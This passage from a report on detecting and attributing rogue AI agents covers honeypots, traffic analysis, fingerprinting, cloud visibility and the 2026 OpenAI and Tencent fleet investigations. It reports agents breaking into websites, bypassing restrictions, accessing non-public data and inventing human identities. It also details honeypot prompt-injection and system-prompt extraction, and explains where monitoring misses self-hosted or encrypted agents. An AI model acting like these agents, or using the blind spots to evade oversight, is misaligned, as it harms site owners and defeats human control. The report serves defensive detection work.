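Only two traces rate high on both counts. The first is users' posted conversations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's observatory collected more than 183,000 of them from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, or about 0.4%. Bollinger and colleagues caution that these are oddities in what AI systems wrote and are not evidence of agents operating autonomously in the wild.

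The evidence for the other trace, excessive thoroughness or skill, is weaker. It comes from three interviews in which experts reasoned that human attackers do no more than they must because their time and energy are limited, whereas an AI agent keeps going. This trace may help an observer tell an AI agent from a human, but it does little to show whether anyone controls the agent, because a closely supervised agent can be just as thorough as an unsupervised one. An observer also has to work out what the goal was before judging that the skill was excessive for it.

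The interviewees disagreed about how promising the whole approach is. One called traffic to model vendors "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Another thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and humans, and advised treating both alike. A third, who had worked on security detection, had spent years trying to flag abnormal behaviour on servers and in browsers automatically, and said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written signatures of known threats had worked better. That experience is what one would expect from the base-rate calculation.

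How much outsiders can see depends on how the operator has set up the agent. When a company runs an agent in its own cloud account, outsiders see almost nothing unless the company makes a mistake, such as leaving a monitoring page open to the public. When an agent is built into a subscription service, outsiders can examine the vendor's security but not the agent's activity. Hybrid agents, which run on local machines and call a model elsewhere, make network connections that outsiders can see. If an agent runs entirely on local machines, outsiders can see almost nothing.

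Bollinger and colleagues also sort traces by who can access them. Anyone can see open traces, semi-open traces require access to a platform or network, and closed traces require internal access, legal powers or physical access to the machine. They find that closed traces, such as a model vendor's logs, are the most informative. Many important criteria therefore fall in the third grade used here, because the observer needs someone else's cooperation to check them. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it. Even a legal order may not produce the records, because some model vendors let business customers switch off the logging of prompts and answers entirely.

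According to the study, nobody has validated its framework on real incidents "because none have been confirmed". The Hugging Face intrusion made that reason outdated within a month.

One incident isn't enough to estimate error rates, because it can show that a rogue agent left a certain trace but not how many rogue agents would leave it or how many innocent ones do. Ordinary security work could provide those numbers, but the teams who respond to attacks don't usually record whether AI took part. One interviewee explained that AI involvement makes no difference to their immediate job of stopping the breach. Until somebody collects these figures, the study's "high" and "medium" are expert opinions, and a host using them in the base-rate calculation has to guess both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

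### How much evidence each observer should demand

The evidence an observer needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an account hosts a rogue agent, W the cost of acting against an innocent account, and M the harm that acting against a rogue one would prevent. On average, acting does more good than harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W ÷ (W + M)

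If the cloud provider suspended all 1,009 flagged accounts, it would stop nine rogue agents and shut out about 1,000 innocent customers. That would be worthwhile only if the average rogue agent threatened more than 111 times the damage of a wrongful suspension. If a wrongful suspension cost a shop $2,000 in lost orders, the average rogue agent would have to threaten more than $222,000 in damage. After two independent tests, suspension would be justified even if a rogue agent threatened only an eighth as much damage as a wrongful suspension.

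*A Survey on Security Metrics* describes the cost of intrusion detection as the expense of running the system plus the damage from intrusions it misses. A host must also count the damage to customers it suspends by mistake, which makes up most of the cost in this example. It can reduce that damage by trying milder measures first. Having an employee spend 15 minutes on each of the 1,009 accounts would take about 250 hours, a modest expense for a large company, and would spare most of the innocent customers.

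Suspending one copy of an agent that has many others prevents little harm, so M is small. The formula therefore sets a higher threshold of evidence for suspending that copy, even though an agent with many copies is more dangerous. The host would do better to find the other copies and coordinate with the companies that run them.

Network operators can often act on what they observe directly, without estimating whether the sender is rogue. They only need to judge whether a block will prevent more harm than it causes, and a short block does less harm than a permanent one if it is a mistake.

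Incident responders need different amounts of evidence for different actions. Hugging Face was right to replace stolen keys before it knew who had taken them, because replacing a key takes little effort. A hostname would not have been nearly enough evidence to publicly accuse OpenAI. Responders should require the most evidence before announcing that nobody is in charge of an agent, because people may then stop looking for an operator who could switch it off.

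A false accusation by a member of the public can harm a private individual. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator but did not publish them, to avoid starting a witch hunt. He did ask GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record, which exposed nobody. Waiting also had a drawback, because the operator kept the agent running for six days after it published the attack.

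## Telling an AI agent from a person or an ordinary script

Every criterion for calling an agent rogue applies only if the actor is an AI agent. A supplier who notices odd visits from the bicycle shop's server cannot assume this, because the visitor could be an employee or a script that repeats the same steps every night without using a language model. Speed and stamina help distinguish a machine from a person. An observer usually also needs signs that the visitor is reading and adapting to what it finds, which help rule out a script.

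### What the common signals show

| Signal | What it suggests | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast or round-the-clock activity | A machine | An ordinary script; several people sharing an account |
| New approaches after each failure | Something that reads the results and adapts | A person; a script with a long list of prepared attempts |
| Explanations and task notes in code or messages | A language model wrote the text | A person pasting in a model's text; a person writing in that style |
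| A sensible reply to an unexpected question | Something that understands language | A person |
| A signed web request | The holder of a particular key sent it | A script or person using the same key |

Timing is the easiest of these to collect, because web servers routinely log when requests arrive. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the web agents of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with one built on the AutoGen toolkit. ChatGPT's agent varied most in the gaps between its requests. Claude's was fast and consistent across trials, while Gemini's was slow but evenly paced. According to the study, timing may change with the task or the website, so a profile recorded while an agent is shopping may not fit the same agent when it looks up statistics.

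The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, found suspicious traffic in its own logs. Fourteen addresses from a home internet provider in an African city appeared for the first time, were active two at a time for 13 hours and then vanished. They made just over 6,000 requests, about seven a minute. GDELT suspected that an AI agent was steering an ordinary browser but said this was unconfirmed. The pattern makes a person unlikely, but an ordinary script could have sent requests just as steadily.

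Failed attempts are more informative. A simple script repeats the failed attempt or works through a fixed list, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI research lab Transluce, describes a visitor that tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics on 6 March 2026. When a plain request failed, the visitor tried a website that extracts the text of other pages, and when that failed too, it wrote a small program. A skilled person could have done this, but the same technique appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, and few people would go to such trouble for thousands of mundane facts.

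Agents also leave writing behind. In May and June 2026, a large group of them used a dormant German wiki as a message board. Willison reproduces a notice in which one agent warned that someone seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order, and named a backup page. A fixed script would not have written that, but a person could have. Names are even less reliable evidence. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes a report that the wiki agents made some edits under a human administrator's name, and another report that agents in a British government test invented human identities.

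A visitor can also identify itself. Most programs send websites a user-agent string, a line of text identifying the program, but anyone can put anything there. A signed web request is much harder to fake. The company behind an agent publishes one of a pair of cryptographic keys and signs each request with the other, secret key, so that a website can check who sent it. However, a valid signature doesn't show that a model chose the action, and observers can't infer anything from a missing signature because ordinary visitors don't sign their requests either.

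### Palisade Research's decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so its owner can treat almost every visitor as hostile and focus on working out what kind of visitor it is. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, built one to look for AI agents among the attackers.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server whose output included planted instructions that a language model might follow. An ordinary attack script cannot follow them, so a visitor that did was either an AI agent or a person. The server then tried to get the visitor to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator. Response times helped rule out people, who need more than 1.5 seconds to read and answer a non-trivial instruction. About 96% of all interactions, including those driven by language models,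 took place within that time.

In about three months, the honeypot logged 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents. Potential agents had passed the test with planted instructions, and confirmed agents had also passed the timing test.

Three is a minimum, because the method misses any agent that ignores planted instructions, as developers train their models to do, and cannot confirm an agent whose model thinks for several seconds before replying. The 11 unconfirmed cases could be slow agents or people who deliberately followed the instructions. The figures count interactions, and one attacker can produce thousands, so they do not mean that only one attacker in five million was an AI agent. They are also out of date. By November 2026,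 attack tools built around AI agents were appearing in real intrusions, according to *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos.

A newer decoy, a website with planted instructions and fake passwords, attracted a visitor within hours. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, the researcher who ran it recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes. The visitor picked out the fake passwords, switched between tools, worked in bursts and changed strategy partway through. The researcher took this behavior as a sign of an AI agent, which is plausible. But all 58 requests came through a single exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users by sending their traffic through shared machines, so some of the variety could have come from a second visitor. A human attacker with several tools would also change strategy.

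### People taken for agents on Moltbook

Observers can also mistake people for autonomous agents. Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents. Within days, its accounts were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, lists reasons to doubt that the posts on Moltbook came from AI agents. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, which showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the same flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.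 *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people also got past the site's check that new members were agents and used their accounts for spam.

Li then tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, whereas an owner who tells it to post immediately disturbs the rhythm. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

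CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Over 14 days, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts were in the autonomous group, 54.8% were in the human-influenced group and 29.9% were in between. Li also looked for the origins of six widespread themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Three of the themes, including the talk of consciousness and the crustacean religion, began with irregular accounts. Li attributed the anti-human manifestos to people, mainly because their share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after an outage that forced owners to reconnect their agents.

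Posting times are better evidence of a machine than of a person. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), a person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week, but an agent may also post irregularly because it decides to stay silent, reaches a usage limit or runs on a laptop that someone has shut down.

If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes therefore scores 0.71. It has to post more than three-quarters of the time to score below 0.5 and count as autonomous. Skipping posts in this way cannot push the score above 1.0, but an interruption can. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours give a CoV of about 1.5, even if nobody has given the agent any instructions.

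Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during the study. If the calculation treats that outage as an ordinary gap in posting, an agent that posted steadily before and after it could look human-influenced. The autonomous share also varied by period. Li found 9.2% for 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February.

Li's main check on the method uses the same outage. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that people actively steering their agents came back first. But Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect the regular agents too. An early return therefore shows only that an owner was paying attention. Elsewhere Li writes that the regular agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did, which contradicts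 Li's inference. Li acknowledges having no posts whose true origin was known.

An AI agent's actual schedule can be uneven. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) set its Moltbook agents to wake every 20 minutes, which would make 504 sessions in a week. They completed about 400, and the researchers had to restart some sessions by hand.

*Form Without Function* (2026) examined the posts and comments of 100 of the site's most active accounts and classed 99 as irregular, but their median gaps between actions were under four minutes. The busiest account made 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person works that fast, but a script submitting prepared text in batches could, just as an AI agent could. Li also suspected that scripts ran four accounts that produced 32.4% of the comments studied and often commented on the same post within seconds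 of one another.

Other researchers' estimates of human control are much lower than Li's. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents resemble their owners, and had to check that people posting in their agents' names were not distorting the results. A rule that combined several features of timing marked 942 of the 10,659 agents, or 8.8%, as possibly under human control. A simpler rule based only on how much the time gaps varied marked 2,142, or 20.1%. The choice of rule alone therefore more than doubled the estimate for the same sample.

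The evidence of automation is stronger for the site as a whole than for any one account. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) contains more than 2.6 million posts, spread almost evenly over 24 hours, whereas activity on human social networks drops at night. This is good evidence that machines sent most of the posts, but thousands of people could be among the accounts without visibly changing the overall pattern. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that its data cannot show whether a given account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

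### The investigations of autumn 2026

In early September 2026, Reuters reported on the German wiki, where agents believed to be OpenAI's had been trading answers to a timed test. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers then searched for the agents' odd names and recurring phrases, and found at least a dozen more sites within days. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry teacher's wiki with nearly 30 agent edits and text-sharing sites with more than 100 messages about Iowa cancer statistics. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly" built the agents, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites in Axios' report to any company. A shared phrase is weak evidence once the press has published it, because anyone can copy it.

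Transluce had better material, from the public archive of urlquery.net, a security service that opens any web address a visitor submits and keeps a report of what happened. Agents with restricted internet access had been using the site as a substitute browser, which left dated records of their work. The records were dated, so the scans from spring could not be imitations of news stories that appeared in September. Cable and colleagues collected about 30,000 scans, from November 2025 to September 2026, and graded the evidence that agents were responsible as higher or moderate confidence. They were less sure about the scans from November, which were simpler and might have come from different agents.

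The scans included attempts to break into three providers of public data. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on two of them, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the wiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. Many of the scans also used a technique that disappeared on the day the wiki went quiet. Because OpenAI had publicly confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, linking the attempts to those agents also linked them to the company. Cable and colleagues made no such direct link for the third target, the University of New Mexico's digital library.

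A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive. These showed more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. Over 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of these tagged requests, 99.6% fitted one question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of how well AI systems find facts online. The question compares the number of school counsellors in four states with the number of students reported as victims of race-related bullying.

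That match is excellent evidence that an AI agent was taking a test, but weaker evidence that the agent was OpenAI's, because any company can use a public test and anyone can type "oai". Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of the lab's reports, includes attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get around website restrictions during test runs. It labels a possible case involving historical newspapers "Model and operator unknown". Canada's national archives received 899 requests, 13 of them hostile, with tactics that resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues declined to attribute the requests with confidence.

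Working for the company Asymmetric Security, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public records for *Rogue Agents Investigation*. They relied on earlier reports for the connection with OpenAI and added detail about what the agents did. For example, they matched the requests for Australian prescription figures with a message on the wiki asking for the same data. They also found that agents had entered several staging sites, which organisations use to test web pages before release. As far as the investigators know, the data the agents retrieved was public. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because the records of some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible.

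In November, Fetterman called the activity "fully traceable through public records". Fetterman relies on OpenAI's statement to link the activity to the company, and uses the records to study how the agents worked. The records show how the agents divided tasks, labelled their work and paused between bursts of requests. But the public record is incomplete, and the investigators disagree about when the activity began. Fetterman dates it from June, while Cable and colleagues found agents using urlquery.net in March.

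The Australian case shows how much a public archive can miss. On 23 September, Cable and colleagues reported a failed attempt on the health institute's site and no sign of a successful one, but warned that private scans might exist. The same day, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents accessed non-public information. Cable and colleagues think the two incidents probably overlap. If so, outsiders had correctly identified the visitor as an AI agent but could not see how far it had got.

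Future cases may be harder to trace. As Fetterman explains, these agents used public websites because their own environment lacked tools such as a browser, and those websites kept records. Attackers who set up their own machines leave fewer such records.

### Identifying the model from its outputs

Once observers are confident that they are dealing with an agent, they may want to know which language model it uses. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a model's fingerprint as an identifiable signature that distinguishes it from other models. Outsiders can use black-box methods, which look for this signature only in the model's replies to questions, but not white-box methods, which look inside the model.

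*One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested a black-box method on 165 models available through OpenRouter, a company that resells access to them. The method puts each question to a model many times, limits the answers to one token (a word or part of a word), and records how often each answer comes up. Models have strong and distinctive preferences for certain answers. By comparing these preferences, the method assigned a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

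The test did better at checking whether a model was the one its seller claimed, with an equal error rate of 7.3%. This means that at one setting it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of others. A shorter version of about 100 questions kept the rate below 11%. This check is useful to a customer who suspects a particular seller of cheating, but less useful to an investigator with no suspect. If the errors were spread evenly, checking an unknown model against all 165 models would produce about 12 false matches.

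A method can also perform much worse on new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise related models by comparing how many tokens each service counts in the same prompt. The method was perfect on the models used to develop it. On a separate set, coverage was only 50%, and it recognised only half of the related pairs it could assess.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent method, makes small changes to a question and compares how the answers of two models shift. On LeaFBench, a standard set of fingerprinting tests, it outperformed earlier black-box methods that need no training of their own. It tests whether one model derives from another, which requires access to the suspected parent, so nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to recognise the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face intrusion. Even a correct match identifies only the model,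 which thousands of unrelated operators may be using.

All of these methods also require questioning the model, and a website can rarely question an agent that visits it. In October 2026, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (*We found a Chinese fleet*, 2026) did manage to exchange messages with running agents, in a group that they traced to Tencent's cloud platform. They asked one agent which model it was. It replied that it was an automated research agent and explained its task, but did not name a model. Other agents in the group called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, but Eicher and colleagues think these agents were probably mistaken.

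## Finding where the agent runs

An AI agent's program and its language model usually run on different companies' machines, often in different countries. An observer who finds one may know nothing about the other. Either the company hosting the program or the model vendor can stop the agent, at least for a while.

The logs of a website that the agent visits may show neither machine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, worked through a program belonging to one of Modal's customers. An investigator can look up an address in the logs to find out which company to ask next, but that company may have to refer the investigator to another.

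### What a cloud provider can see

To rent out machines, a cloud provider has to know which account started each machine, its region and hardware, how hard its processors work from hour to hour, and how much data it sends to which addresses. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers already have most of the information they need to estimate how much computing power a job uses, and whether it is training an AI model or running a finished one. They would not have to read the customer's data.

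This approach is better at finding models than at finding agents' programs. A large model needs specialised chips with a lot of memory, because the weights alone take up

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, so anyone who runs one in the cloud has to rent expensive hardware, which the provider will notice. But the agent's program spends most of its time waiting for the model's replies and can run on the cheapest cloud server. The bicycle shop's agent would look like a small website or a nightly backup on a graph of processor use.

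Even if a provider is sure that a customer is running a language model, the model may not be acting as an agent. It could be translating product manuals or answering questions in a chat window, with the same hardware and a similar pattern of use.

To learn more, the provider would have to inspect the machine, and it would then no longer be an outside observer. It can usually copy the disk and memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others) and might find the agent's instructions, notes and keys there. Providers have good reason not to do this routinely, because other customers keep medical records and trade secrets on the same kind of machine. Inspecting a particular server is much easier to justify after a complaint about it.

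Encryption can make inspection useless. If only the customer holds the key to an encrypted disk, the provider can learn very little from a copy of the disk. The provider can still read an ordinary program's working data in memory, because that data has to stay readable while the program runs. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt the memory, so that even the owner of the hardware cannot read it. The provider still sees the account, the level of use and the destinations of the traffic, so it could tell that a confidential machine was calling a model vendor all night, but not what the calls were for.

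### Traffic to model vendors

A network operator, such as an internet provider, has less information. It sees the addresses at both ends of a connection, the time and the amount of data, but encryption usually hides the content. It can often see the website's name too, because many computers send it unencrypted when they connect. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, note that a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides this name, although the address or the computer's earlier lookup of the name may still reveal it.

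Destinations are useful because an agent has to call its model before each step. If a vendor runs the model, the agent connects repeatedly to one of a fairly small number of companies. Bollinger and colleagues call this the "inference chokepoint". They expect it to matter more as models do more of their reasoning at the time of use, since every step of that reasoning has to go through a vendor's servers.

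The traffic shows that something on a machine uses a language model, but not that the model is choosing actions, because an email program that summarises messages connects to the same vendors. A network operator also cannot tell an approved application from an unapproved script if both call the same vendor, as Canale and Soulis point out, because the operator cannot see which program opened the connection.

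Sometimes even the destination of a connection is unclear. Several vendors use content-delivery networks, which handle traffic for many unrelated websites from the same addresses, and other companies resell access to models under their own names. To recognise model services on a laptop's connections, Canale and Soulis had to compile a catalogue of 184 entries, and they warn that such a list soon goes out of date.

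The size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal more than their destination. Canale and Soulis cite an experiment in which Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of the encrypted pieces to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's responses and work out the topic of 53%. They also cite AgentPrint, a system that identified which agent had produced a sample of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Using these methods requires recording the traffic along its route and training a classifier on known examples, which would not include a freelancer's new script. An internet provider that used the methods on everyone would also learn a lot about its customers' private conversations.

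An agent that uses a self-hosted model sends no traffic to model vendors. If the agent's program and the model run on the same machine, their messages never leave it. If they run on two machines belonging to the same operator, the messages may cross the internet, but they go to an address that isn't listed in any catalogue of model services. A cloud provider might still notice hardware that the operator rents, but if the operator owns the hardware, outsiders can observe only what the agent does in public, such as visiting websites.

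Some operators expose their machines to the internet by mistake. Researchers can find them by sending a harmless request to a large number of addresses and noting which programs answer. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) reported in March that such scans had found more than 40,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw, the program behind Moltbook's agents. Many of these copies may call a vendor's model, so the count does not show how many people host models themselves. Researchers can look for exposed models in the same way, because the common programs for running them also answer requests in recognisable ways.

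A scan misses every machine that its operator has protected properly, and operators with something to hide have more reason than most to protect theirs. It also finds a machine's address but not its owner. Public registers usually name the internet provider or cloud company that holds the address, and only that company knows which customer was using it on a particular day. A scan can therefore find many exposed machines but very few that a researcher could link to a named organisation.

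### Detecting agents on company laptops

Canale and Soulis studied a much better-placed observer, a company looking for unapproved agents on its own Windows laptops. Their program, Agent Detector, is meant to run every hour with full system rights. It can detect which programs are running and which of them opened each connection, but it does not read prompts or files. An outside observer such as a cloud provider or network operator would normally have only a fraction of this evidence.

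The study sorts that evidence into six layers. The table compares the evidence two agents left on the same laptop: Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, and a short Python script that called Anthropic's model service and ran commands.

| Layer of evidence | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | A program in a recognisable location | Only the general-purpose Python program |
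| Running processes | It had started command windows | It had started a command window |
| Network | A connection to Anthropic | A connection to Anthropic |
| Installation | An editor extension, a software package and a launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent changes in its project folder | None |

Without access to the laptop, an observer of the script would have only the connection to Anthropic, which a simple chat program also makes.

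The script's behaviour is not distinctive either. Canale and Soulis built what they call behavioural twins, which run the same script with the same timing but contact an ordinary service, such as a public index of Python software, instead of a language model. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, for the reason explained in the verifiability test. To tell them apart, it needs to identify the service being contacted.

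The test used 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which behaved like agents. The artificial agents connected to real services and ran harmless commands, but used invalid keys so that no model replied. One simple rule based on behaviour caught nine of the 12 agents, and another caught ten. Both rules also flagged the three agent-like programs and a routine software installation. Agent Detector, which combined behaviour with the identity of the service, flagged none of the harmless programs and caught all 12 agents in most of its five runs. In a second set of runs with administrator rights, it caught 11.

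Those scores overstate the detector's accuracy because Canale and Soulis corrected it after seeing it fail on some of the same tests, scanned each agent seconds after it started, and used a single laptop. They calculate that, with so few cases, even a perfect score is compatible with a detector whose flags are correct only 74% of the time.

The timing of scans seriously limits Agent Detector. It relies on the laptop's temporary record of the names it has looked up to identify vendors that share addresses with other websites. In one experiment, 12 agents kept their connections open for six minutes, but the detector could not identify any of the vendors after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses used only for its model service, so the detector can recognise a connection to Anthropic at any time.

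An agent that called Anthropic's service intermittently showed up in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. If each hourly scan had the same independent chance of catching it, the chance of at least one detection in an eight-hour day would be

1 − (25 ÷ 40)⁸ ≈ 98%

A script that ran for only five seconds would be much harder to detect, because an hourly scan has about a 0.14% chance of falling within those five seconds. Agent Detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, and another that ran inside a virtual machine on the laptop. Even a company that completely controls its laptops and searches them regularly therefore can't be sure that it has no unapproved agents.

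### The fleet on Tencent Cloud

In October 2026, volunteer investigators with no special access traced a group of agents to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. From 28 September to 8 October, the agents tried to extract visitor statistics from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. They tried to find out, for example, which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people chose as their destination. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) gives the investigators' final count as 2,818 attempts, most of which failed.

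The agents sent many of their requests through urlquery.net, a public scanning service that OpenAI's agents had also used as a substitute browser, so in Amap's own logs those visits would have appeared to come from a security company. The investigators instead looked at where the agents collected their results. The agents used temporary inboxes on webhook.site, which records everything sent to an inbox and the address from which it was created. *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could read 15 of the inboxes for the Amap task on 4 October, and that 14 of those had been created from Tencent Cloud. According to TMTPost's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, by the next day they had examined 17 inboxes, all created from Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong.

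This was good evidence of where the agents' programs were running, but anyone can rent a server from Tencent Cloud. The requests that the programs sent straight to the inboxes gave a more specific clue. They had passed through a proxy, a machine that forwards traffic for others, and carried its name, "hysandbox-ats". FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026) reports that Tencent had obtained a security certificate on 18 August for web addresses ending in "hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com".

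Browsers use such certificates to check that they have reached the right website, and public logs list them, so outsiders can search for names like this one. The name made Tencent a far more likely operator than one of its customers. A customer could in theory have copied Tencent's name, since whoever sets up a proxy can call it anything. But the certificate was almost six weeks older than the first recorded requests to Amap, and an ordinary customer would have had little reason to imitate an obscure internal system.

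The agents' dates were weak evidence for the same conclusion. The agents labelled work done late in the evening, Greenwich time, with the next day's date, as a computer set to Chinese time would. But Singapore and Western Australia use the same time as China.

The investigators had more trouble identifying the team. Perez and colleagues wrote in their preliminary report that the fleet was "likely from Tencent Hy". "Hy" is short for Hunyuan, Tencent's family of language models. In *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, Downing (2026) also took the proxy's name as a sign of Hunyuan models. Eicher and colleagues were more cautious in the full report, published on 14 October, and called the sandbox "consistent with" Hunyuan's infrastructure.

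Two days later, Tencent acknowledged the agents were its own. It said it had been using them to evaluate other companies' models and had not intended them to browse in this way. Its Hunyuan unit said the activity had not come from Hunyuan models and that a review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. The company promised tighter network controls and better monitoring. FintecDaily reported that an unnamed source close to Tencent had already given a similar account and said the agents belonged to an evaluation department separate from the Hunyuan team.

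The investigators had therefore found the right company, but they had probably inferred the wrong model from the sandbox's name. One department can easily use a system that another department built or named. Tencent's admission is more convincing than its denial because it embarrassed the company, while the denial protected one of its main products. Outsiders cannot check the denial without Tencent's records.

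The agents' own statements were little help. About 19% of the tags on their scans contained the word "claude", TMTPost reports. Perez and colleagues considered this almost certainly a mistake, since the agents' code looked more like the work of Tencent's Hy4 or of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. If Tencent is right that it was testing other companies' models, the model wasn't Hy4, and GLM remains a good candidate. Claude also becomes slightly more plausible, since it is another company's model too, but the style of the code still counts against it. TMTPost mentions that the software running the agents may have told them they were Claude Code, which would also explain the tags.

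One agent also told the investigators that it was running in a restricted Tencent "hysandbox". It could have read this in their preliminary report, which mentioned the proxy by name and advertised their message service to the agents in hidden text. The inbox records and the certificate are better evidence because they existed before the report did.

### Checking whether an agent has copied itself

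As many as 14 of Tencent's agents were working at once. Tencent's account of an evaluation makes it much more likely that a program started a separate agent for each test question. An outsider who saw one agent on Monday and 14 on Friday might suspect that the first had copied itself, since that would produce the same increase.

New inboxes could also give a false impression that the fleet was spreading or covering its tracks. On 5 October, a stranger left a message in one of the fleet's inboxes, telling its operator to change its infrastructure. The agents stopped within an hour and came back that afternoon, and several new inboxes soon appeared. Perez and colleagues noticed that the agents had first gone back to the old inbox, and that the new ones appeared only after it reached the service's limit of 50 requests.

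How visible a real copy would be depends on what the agent has to move. Under the strict definition of replication, the copy must include the model's weights. Sending 140 gigabytes over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes

140 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

A cloud provider or network operator could notice a transfer of that size, although a large backup would look similar. If the weights are public, the new machine can download them from a model hub, as thousands of people do. Under the looser definition, the agent needs to send only its program and settings, which may be smaller than a photo file.

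A cloud provider can see a new machine start in a customer's account, which may be a sign that an agent is copying itself. But automatic scaling also starts identical machines when a website gets busy. Other signs of copying have ordinary explanations too.

| Possible sign of self-copying | Ordinary explanation | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The same program starts on another machine in the account | Automatic scaling, or a replacement after a crash | The provider's log of what requested the machine |
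| The same program appears at another cloud company | The operator is moving or keeping a backup | The operator's deployment records |
| A second address calls the vendor with the agent's key | The operator has installed the program on a laptop | The vendor's logs and the operator's explanation |
| Many similar agents appear together | A test program has started them | The test program's log |

The provider's log is the most useful of these. If the scaling service requested the new machine under a rule that the freelancer set months ago, the agent did not decide to copy itself. If the request used the agent's credentials, the agent probably made it, but the freelancer may have asked it to. Automatic scaling should stop adding machines when the shop has few visitors, so it is also worth investigating if the number of machines keeps growing overnight.

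Automatic scaling also normally stays within accounts that the operator has already set up. An agent that opened an account with a second cloud company and moved there would depart from this pattern, but neither company could easily see it. Each would see only one customer with one small server. They would have to compare the programs on their customers' machines to discover the copy, so Bollinger and colleagues rate this kind of detection as feasible mainly for someone with a regulator's powers.

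Whether a population of copies grows also depends on how quickly people remove them. Canale and Soulis model this for the unapproved tools that agents build inside companies, some of which can build further tools. If every item can reproduce and employees add no new ones, their equation becomes

N(next month) = (1 − δ + σ) × N(this month)

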